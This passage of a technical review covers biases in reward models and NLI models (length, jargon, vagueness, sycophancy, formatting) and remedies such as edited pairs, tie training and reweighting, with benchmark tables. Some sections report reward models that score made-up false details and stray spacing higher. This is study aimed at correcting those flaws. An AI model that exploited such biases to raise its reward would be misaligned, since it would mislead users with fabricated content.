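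They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to take both responses as input together and predict the better one, rather than score each separately. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| With pairs from other prompts | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

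The gain on hard chat is large, but accuracy on reasoning fell by four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface artifacts matter less for mathematics and code, which would explain why accuracy there didn't improve but not why it fell.

They also used each reward model to label responses for training a policy with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the new reward model raised the policy's length-corrected win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and cut its average answer from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. ODIN, which corrects only for length, reached 48.3% and did slightly better on a second benchmark, MT-Bench. Most of the improvement could therefore come from fixing length bias. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only slightly, to 51.7%.

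Even with the new pairs, a reward model could fit all the data by choosing the relevant response when only one is relevant, and the longer response when both are. It would then still favor length in ordinary comparisons, where both responses are usually on topic. The shorter answers suggest that the reward model did not rely entirely on this rule. But the method does little to prevent sycophancy, because an answer borrowed from another prompt rarely agrees with the user's opinion.

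### Adding a bias to the rejected response

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness by editing the responses themselves. For example, the jargon version of "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis."

To measure a bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it again. The reward model compares these two versions. Since both have gone through GPT-4o, a general liking for its wording should affect both scores. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers report two measures:

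- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share in which its preference differs from the human majority's.

A skew of 50% isn't necessarily ideal, because people also have preferences about these features. They chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while four published reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time on average.

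The correction starts from training pairs in which neither response has the feature. GPT-4o adds the feature to the rejected response, and the original chosen response is still labelled as preferred. The fine-tuning data contained 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, plus some ordinary pairs for structure and jargon. Fine-tuning the four reward models on this data lowered average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and reduced the average distance between the models' skew and the human skew from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

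The averages hide large differences between the features. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
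| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, the models' skew was already at or below the human level, so training them further against these features probably overcorrected.

The design makes overcorrection likely. In every edited pair, the response with the feature loses, and that response was already the worse one before the edit. The model can therefore learn a new shortcut in the opposite direction, treating the feature as a sign of a bad answer. To avoid this, a developer would need to measure how far human preferences skew toward the feature, then stop training when the model's skew matches.

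### Training on ties

Ties offer a way to discourage a feature without pushing the model in the opposite direction. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, add pairs of equally good responses that differ only in features that shouldn't matter, and choose the winner of each at random. Their analysis covers DPO with log-linear policies, in which each response's implied score is a weighted sum of features. If $m$ is the gap between the scores of the two responses, the average loss over both possible labels is

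$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big].$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap $m$ is zero, and rises to 1.13 when the gap is 2. Its slope is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(m/2)$, or 0.38 at a gap of 2, so training narrows the gap whichever response the model favours. The same loss would work for a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

According to Moya and colleagues, a model comes to rely on an irrelevant feature either because the feature is more common in chosen responses or because it varies together with a feature that matters. More preference data from the same source would not remove either cause. The product of experts failed because of the second cause when longer answers were also better. A pair labeled as a tie avoids this problem because its responses differ in length but not in quality. This works only if the longer response is no better,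 which someone has to judge.

*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' post on the work, describes an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose between two hotels. In the training data, useful features such as ratings were correlated with irrelevant ones such as street numbers, and the tests suppressed or reversed the correlation. Changing a street number is an easy way to create a perfect tie, but it is much harder to remove half the words from an explanation without losing anything useful.

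Leaving some features unvaried should do less damage with ties than with edits that change the label. A tie affects only the features that differ between its two responses, so a bias that the ties don't vary stays roughly as it was. In Joshi and He's linear model, by contrast, incomplete edits made a reliable feature look useless.

Random labels leave the bias in the original pairs in place, so the ties have to counteract it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels every tie against the favoured style and weights the ties so that their average style difference cancels that of the original pairs. This corrects the average directly, but it needs an assumption that random labels don't, and that assumption can fail when a dataset mixes formats, such as multiple-choice and free-text answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also label in one direction, but they don't choose weights to cancel the bias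 in the original data.

A developer may also need fewer ties than an editor can produce. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues train a model on the ordinary pairs first and then select the ties with the largest score gaps. Under their assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with score gap $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, which makes a tie with a gap of 2 about 12 times as useful as one with a gap of 0.5. In their experiments, selected ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number chosen at random. RRM's filter similarly discards ties on which the model is already close to indifferent.

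Ties can also do harm. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarization worse, while DPO variants that give ties their own probability avoided this decline. This suggests that adding ties to a standard preference loss is risky, but the result may not carry over from near-equal translations to pairs edited to differ in one irrelevant feature.

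### Would ordinary data have helped as much?

Huang and colleagues' main criticism was that the gain from edited data disappeared when the training sets were the same size. RRM's main results are open to the same criticism, because the new reward model trained on 3.4 times as many pairs as the ordinary one. There is no separate control for the extra training or for the selection of difficult pairs. Extra ordinary pairs probably would not have shortened the policy's answers by 29%, because the chosen response was longer than the rejected one in about 60% of the original pairs. But extra pairs could account for part of the gain on RewardBench.

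Bharadwaj and colleagues compare each reward model with the same model before fine-tuning. A better control would fine-tune it on the same pairs with the rejected responses left unedited. Any difference between the two fine-tuned models would then come from the edits. For vagueness, where skew fell by 30 points, another thousand ordinary pairs seem very unlikely to have done as well. It is less certain that the edits caused the smaller changes for length and structure.

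In the DynaCF study, Liu and colleagues avoid this objection by using edits only to decide how much weight each existing pair gets. If removing surface features from the chosen response reduces the score gap from 1.0 to 0.6, the change is 0.4 and the pair's weight falls to 0.6. A change in the gap's sign adds a further penalty, and no weight falls below 0.1. The table compares RM-Bench results for this method and for ordinary training on the same preference data.

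| Backbone | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| | DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| | DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

Unlike most corrections, this one raised accuracy on Hard with almost no loss on Easy. But the weights have to be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, the smaller backbone's overall accuracy was 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training.

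### Tests on changes that nobody trained on

Joshi and He found the damage by testing on types of edit missing from the training data. The closest reward-model equivalent is *reWordBench* (2025), which changes RewardBench inputs in ways that should preserve their meaning or the ranking of the two responses. Some changes, such as paraphrases, apply to any text, while others target code, mathematics or safety prompts. Reward models with top scores on RewardBench were all brittle under small changes.

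reWordBench is only half of a contrast set, because its edits keep the correct ranking. A reward model could pass by ignoring small changes of every kind, including one that turns a right answer into a wrong one. A full contrast set would also include edits like the one from "largest" to "second largest". Language models wrote some of the paraphrases, and the researchers checked their meaning only on a small scale, so a few apparent failures may be justified.

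*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) compares its method, Crome, with ordinary training and with RRM on reWordBench, using three backbones. Crome trains on edits that change an answer's quality and on tied pairs that differ mainly in irrelevant features. Testing on reWordBench is broader than measuring only the features a method edited, though the benchmark's paraphrases and formatting changes may still resemble some of the tied pairs used in training.

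Most of the other evidence is narrower. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained one model on 500 edits each for length, jargon and vagueness. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, almost as much as with separate training, while RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9 points on average. This suggests that the three corrections don't interfere much. But the test covers only those three features, so it would not detect an increase in sycophancy. Joshi, who also worked on this study, had found that edits without a specific target cover too little. The newer study avoids part of that problem by targeting named biases, and its results support only the claim that those biases can shrink.

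With the smaller backbone, DynaCF gains 3.8 points on the Normal level of RM-Bench. This is somewhat better evidence, because the responses in each Normal pair have matching formatting, so a weaker preference for formatting cannot by itself explain the gain.

### Artifacts of the editor

In NLI, the words crowd workers inserted gave away some of the new labels. GPT-4o could leave clearer traces, since language models repeated themselves far more than people did when writing NLI hypotheses. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, GPT-4o rewrites only the rejected response, so a reward model could lower its loss by learning to recognize GPT-4o's editing style and giving it lower scores. The paired rewrites in their test reduce the effect of this shortcut on the results but don't prevent the model from learning it.

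RRM avoids this problem by using existing responses, and DynaCF mostly avoids it by using fixed rules and never using the edited text as a preference label in training. Tie training is less vulnerable to the problem than one-directional labelling because the edited version wins half the time. But if the edit introduces mistakes, training on the tie teaches the model that mistakes don't matter.

Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original examples from edited ones. BERT identified edited film reviews with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so the edits had left a recognizable trace. On the NLI data, its accuracy was 64.8% for edited premises and 69.7% for edited hypotheses, close to the 66.7% expected from always choosing the more common answer. A developer could run the same test on rewritten responses before training a reward model and, if the classifier can tell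 them from the originals, rewrite the chosen responses as well.

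## Do stronger pretrained models make debiasing unnecessary?

Stronger pretrained models have reduced the need for debiasing in NLI but haven't removed it. On the HANS test set, switching to a stronger model often raised accuracy more than debiasing did, probably because stronger models learn more from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. But large language models also learn shortcuts during pretraining, and preference data may contain too few clear counterexamples for a stronger model to learn from.

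### Robustness to new kinds of text

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gave early reason for optimism. It compared thirteen models, from word counters to RoBERTa, by training each on text from one source and testing it on text from another. The pretrained models usually lost less accuracy than the others. On a sentence-similarity task, an older recurrent network's score fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. BERT trained on MultiNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on that genre, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

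The MultiNLI result is weak evidence about shortcuts, since all the genres came from the same writing task. Model size didn't explain the robustness, since larger versions of BERT lost about as much performance on new sources as smaller ones. RoBERTa did better than BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues point to its larger and more varied pretraining data. The amount of text can't be the whole reason, since some of the weaker models used word vectors trained on far more text than BERT was.

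### Learning from a few hundred counterexamples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested pretrained models on challenge sets that check whether a model relies on word overlap. They trained each model five times on MultiNLI and five times on the Quora question pairs. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

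| Backbone | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Better backbones did much better on HANS with no debiasing at all. To find out why, Tu and colleagues removed the evidence against the overlap rule from MultiNLI:

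1. For each neutral or contradiction pair, compute the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise.
2. Delete the pairs with the highest shares.
3. Train the models on the remaining data and test them on HANS.
4. Repeat with larger deletions, and compare with deleting equally many random pairs.

Accuracy on HANS fell as they deleted more of these counterexamples. When 6.4% of the data was gone, most pretrained models did little better than guessing, as if they had never been pretrained. Random deletions of the same size did no harm. Pretraining alone had therefore not taught the models that word order matters for entailment. They also needed examples in the training data, though not many. Only 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs are non-entailments in which every hypothesis word appears in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues found 261, so the two studies must have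 counted differently.) Deleting 6.4% of the data removes about 25,000 pairs, so the models probably learned from pairs with partial overlap as well.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generalize from rare patterns but don't extrapolate to new ones. One of their results doesn't fully fit this conclusion. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples are to the lexical overlap rule, yet RoBERTa base beat BERT base by 11 to 13 points on all three HANS rules. RoBERTa must have applied something it learned from one kind of counterexample to the others, or something it learned in pretraining.

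The gains did not extend to PAWS, although the Quora data contain 247 similar counterexamples. PAWS questions are longer and harder to tell apart. One pair consists of "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the same question with "poor" and "rich" swapped. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on examples from the challenge sets, all models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. The number of counterexamples a pretrained model needs therefore depends on how hard the distinction is.

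It also takes longer to learn from them. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training when MultiNLI accuracy levelled off would miss much of the gain on HANS.

### Is a better backbone worth more than debiasing?

*Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) found that increasing model size improved accuracy on HANS only beyond a certain point. Four small versions of BERT, with 4 to 42 million parameters, scored between 50% and 52% on HANS, although their MultiNLI accuracy ranged from 67% to 80%. BERT base, with 110 million parameters, scored 69% on HANS, and RoBERTa large scored 82%. But ALBERT, which reuses the same weights across layers and has only 11 million parameters, also scored 69%, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the difference.

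Three studies report the effect of both a better backbone and some other remedy on HANS. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Study | Change of backbone | Effect of the change | Remedy | Effect on the weaker backbone | Effect on the stronger backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Recurrent network to BERT base | +11.8 | Best correction for overlap | +3.1 | +6.8 |
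| Tu and colleagues | BERT base to RoBERTa base | +11.6 | Training on related datasets too | +5.7 | −1.3 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | BERT base to RoBERTa large | +26.0 | HEX | −3.4 | Not tested |

The stronger backbone did better each time, but the last two rows are weak evidence about debiasing. One used training on related datasets, which is a general way to improve a model, not a correction for overlap. The other used HEX, which removes the part of BERT's representation that resembles a simpler model's. HEX also cut MultiNLI accuracy from 84% to 56%, so it failed in this single run. Clark and colleagues' result is the most useful because their correction helped the stronger backbone more than the weaker one, which suggests that the gains from better pretraining and from debiasing can add up.

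Bhargava and colleagues also give a reason to doubt how much debiasing had achieved. Their ordinary BERT base scored 54% on HANS with one training program but averaged 69% over 16 runs with another, about the same as many debiased models. Published figures for ordinary BERT base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. Comparing debiased models with a badly trained baseline can therefore exaggerate the benefit of debiasing.

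However, a high HANS score did not mean the overlap bias was gone. Bhargava and colleagues took MultiNLI examples on which BERT or RoBERTa had low confidence and inserted, deleted or exchanged random characters in some of the words. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailments and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions, although random damage should not favor either label. The models seem to have defaulted to "entailment" when the damage obscured the details.

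### Fine-tuning can bring a shortcut back

Fine-tuning on biased data can also make a strong model rely on a shortcut much more than it did before. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) first had RoBERTa large classify pairs without any NLI training, by putting a blank between premise and hypothesis and comparing the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the blank. It then fine-tuned the model on 512 examples per label.

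| RoBERTa large | MultiNLI | HANS | SNLI | Challenge set for SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 51.1% | 62.6% | 49.7% | 64.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 84.3% | 54.8% | 88.1% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty | 82.7% | 60.2% | 87.6% | 55.4% |

As the amount of training data grew, accuracy on the lexical overlap cases of HANS went to 100% for entailments and below 10% for non-entailments. Utama and colleagues see this as forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites useful knowledge from pretraining. Their remedy penalizes each weight $\theta_i$ for moving away from its pretrained value $\theta_i^*$:

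$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance. The penalty recovered most of the loss on HANS and about a third of it on the SNLI challenge set.

RoBERTa large scored 77% to 82% on HANS after training on all of MultiNLI, so fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. The number of counterexamples may explain the difference. A random sample of 1,536 MultiNLI pairs would contain about three non-entailments with complete overlap, which would be too few even for a strong backbone.

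### Shortcuts from pretraining

Prompting a large language model to perform NLI avoids the artifacts of an NLI training set, but pretraining creates biases too. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, all long superseded. They suspected that the models were more likely to predict entailment when the hypothesis matched what they had learned in pretraining.

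To test this, they first asked each model whether the hypothesis by itself was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they had judged the hypothesis true as when they had not. About a tenth of the random premises entailed the hypothesis by accident, but that seems too few to explain the whole difference.

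This familiarity bias strongly affected accuracy. McKenna and colleagues used a score on which random answers get 0 and perfect ones get 100. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on examples where familiarity pointed to the right label and 10.8 where it pointed to the wrong one. PaLM scored 31.5 on the second group, and on another dataset its two scores were only four points apart. Replacing names with placeholders such as "location X" narrowed the gap for all three models on the main dataset. Telling the models to ignore what they knew changed little.

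The models also favoured "entailment" when the verb in the hypothesis was more common than the one in the premise. This rule often works, because a specific statement entails a more general one and general words tend to be more common. "Whisper" entails "talk", for example, but not the other way round. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, May 2025) tested newer models for the same bias, before and after fine-tuning on a dataset of valid but counterfactual inferences.

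| Model | Rule right, before | Rule wrong, before | Rule right, after | Rule wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

For the three smaller models, nearly all the improvement came from examples that fit the frequency rule. Before fine-tuning, the largest model was the most accurate both on examples that fit the rule and on those that didn't, but it also had the largest gap between the two, at 14 points, so scale had not made it less dependent on the rule.

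*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (May 2025) reports that fine-tuning large language models on NLI improved in-distribution accuracy but caused a large drop out of distribution. It also reports that recent language models were much more robust than BERT-type models. None of these studies covers the models of 2026, which may have smaller biases.

### An automated search for biases in a leading reward model

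Reward models now use much stronger backbones than BERT, but Fein and colleagues still found several biases in recent ones. They had to decide in advance which biases to measure. In February 2026, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* and applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time.

1. A language model reads responses with their rewards and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones.
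2. Another language model rewrites responses to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better.
4. The features that raise the reward most and please the judge least go on to the next round, where a language model proposes variations on them.
5. The survivors go through a further test on new prompts, with three different models doing the rewriting.

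A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which passed a final statistical test for both criteria.

One finding began with a typing error in a response about politics. Spelling mistakes and repeated words lowered the reward, but extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91 points, even though the judge preferred the spaced version only 22% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.91 corresponds to a 71% probability that people prefer the response with extra spaces. The bias appeared in most conversational topics.

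Made-up detail had a larger effect. When users asked about events that never happened, adding specific false details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred those versions only 16% of the time. This evidence comes from one reward model and a non-human judge, but few people would want either feature in a response. The reward model's Llama 3.1 backbone had surely read enough text to recognize that triple spaces are unusual, but that knowledge evidently doesn't ensure that the reward depends on it in the right way.

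### When the prompt changes which style is right

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tested whether reward models adapt to what a user asks for. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 requests, varying features such as formality, length and technicality. They then wrote a new prompt for each response that made it the best of the four. In one example, a terse definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty one with a request for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers.

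Each response is right for its own prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt would therefore order 50% of pairs correctly and pick the best of four 25% of the time, whatever style it preferred. The best of 24 models scored 70.0% on pairs, and several other strong ones scored between 65% and 68%. No model picked the best of four more than 49.3% of the time. These strong models clearly used the prompt, but a general preference for certain styles often seems to have outweighed it. Some errors may be debatable, since language models also decided which response fitted which prompt, and people checked only a fifth of the examples.

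The models ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters, yet the best on pairs had an 8-billion-parameter backbone. The largest models were general language models prompted to act as judges, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Among trained reward models of the same size, Skywork's first version scored 64.7% with a Llama backbone. Its second version scored 68.0% with Llama and 70.0% with Qwen, so the newer training recipe made at least as much difference as the backbone.

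### The same backbone can rely on different cues

How a model computes the reward also matters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two kinds of reward model from the same six language models, using the same data and loss. One was the ordinary, or explicit, kind, and the other was the implicit kind that DPO defines through a response's probability. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

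One suggested reason was that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit one, but never produced a correct route.

They argue instead that implicit models depend more on the exact words. When training raises the reward of an answer that begins with "Yes", an explicit model may also score one that begins with "Correct" higher, if its internal states for the two answers are similar. An implicit model raises the reward by making "Yes" more probable as the first word. This leaves less probability for "Correct", so the reward of an equally good answer that begins with it can fall. An explicit reward model from the Tulu family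 also does better on RMGAP than its DPO counterpart, scoring 62.7% against 55.4%.

### Why scale may help less with preference data

If Tu and colleagues are right, a stronger pretrained model still needs counterexamples to overcome a shortcut, and some shortcuts in preference data have very few. Suppose that in 1,000 of 100,000 pairs, only one response names a source. Annotators check the sources and choose that response in 950 pairs, but reject it in the other 50 because the source is made up. A reward model that ignores sources has an average loss of 0.69 on these 1,000 pairs. One that always favours the named source, with the right degree of confidence, has a loss of 0.20. Learning whether a source is real can then reduce the loss by at most 0.20, and only 50 pairs are counterexamples to the shortcut. As PAWS showed, even a few hundred counterexamples may not be enough for a difficult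 distinction.

For other biases, there may be no counterexamples. Extra spaces between words, for example, are presumably so rare in preference data that hardly any pair shows whether people like them.

With length, by contrast, reward models have plenty of evidence that longer isn't always better, because the shorter response wins in over 40% of pairs in many datasets. But many of those choices are close calls or mistakes. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, found that exposure to noisy data made pretrained models less robust than older ones. NLI models could also learn from rare examples by training for many epochs, whereas Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models did worse on new pairs after the first epoch.

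The few direct comparisons of model size have mixed results. In the DynaCF study, doubling the backbone from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on the Hard level of RM-Bench by 8.5 points, about as much as debiasing the smaller model did. Debiasing the larger model still added 4.6 points. Verhoeven and colleagues found much the same biases in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with planted shortcuts. On one instruction-following task, raising the share of spurious data from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy after DPO by 1.6, 3.2 and 4.2 points, respectively, though the largest model remained the most accurate.

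A stronger pretrained model can't correct a bias that the annotators share. If annotators choose confident false answers because they don't check the facts, the labels will favor those answers, and a stronger model will learn to predict those labels more accurately.
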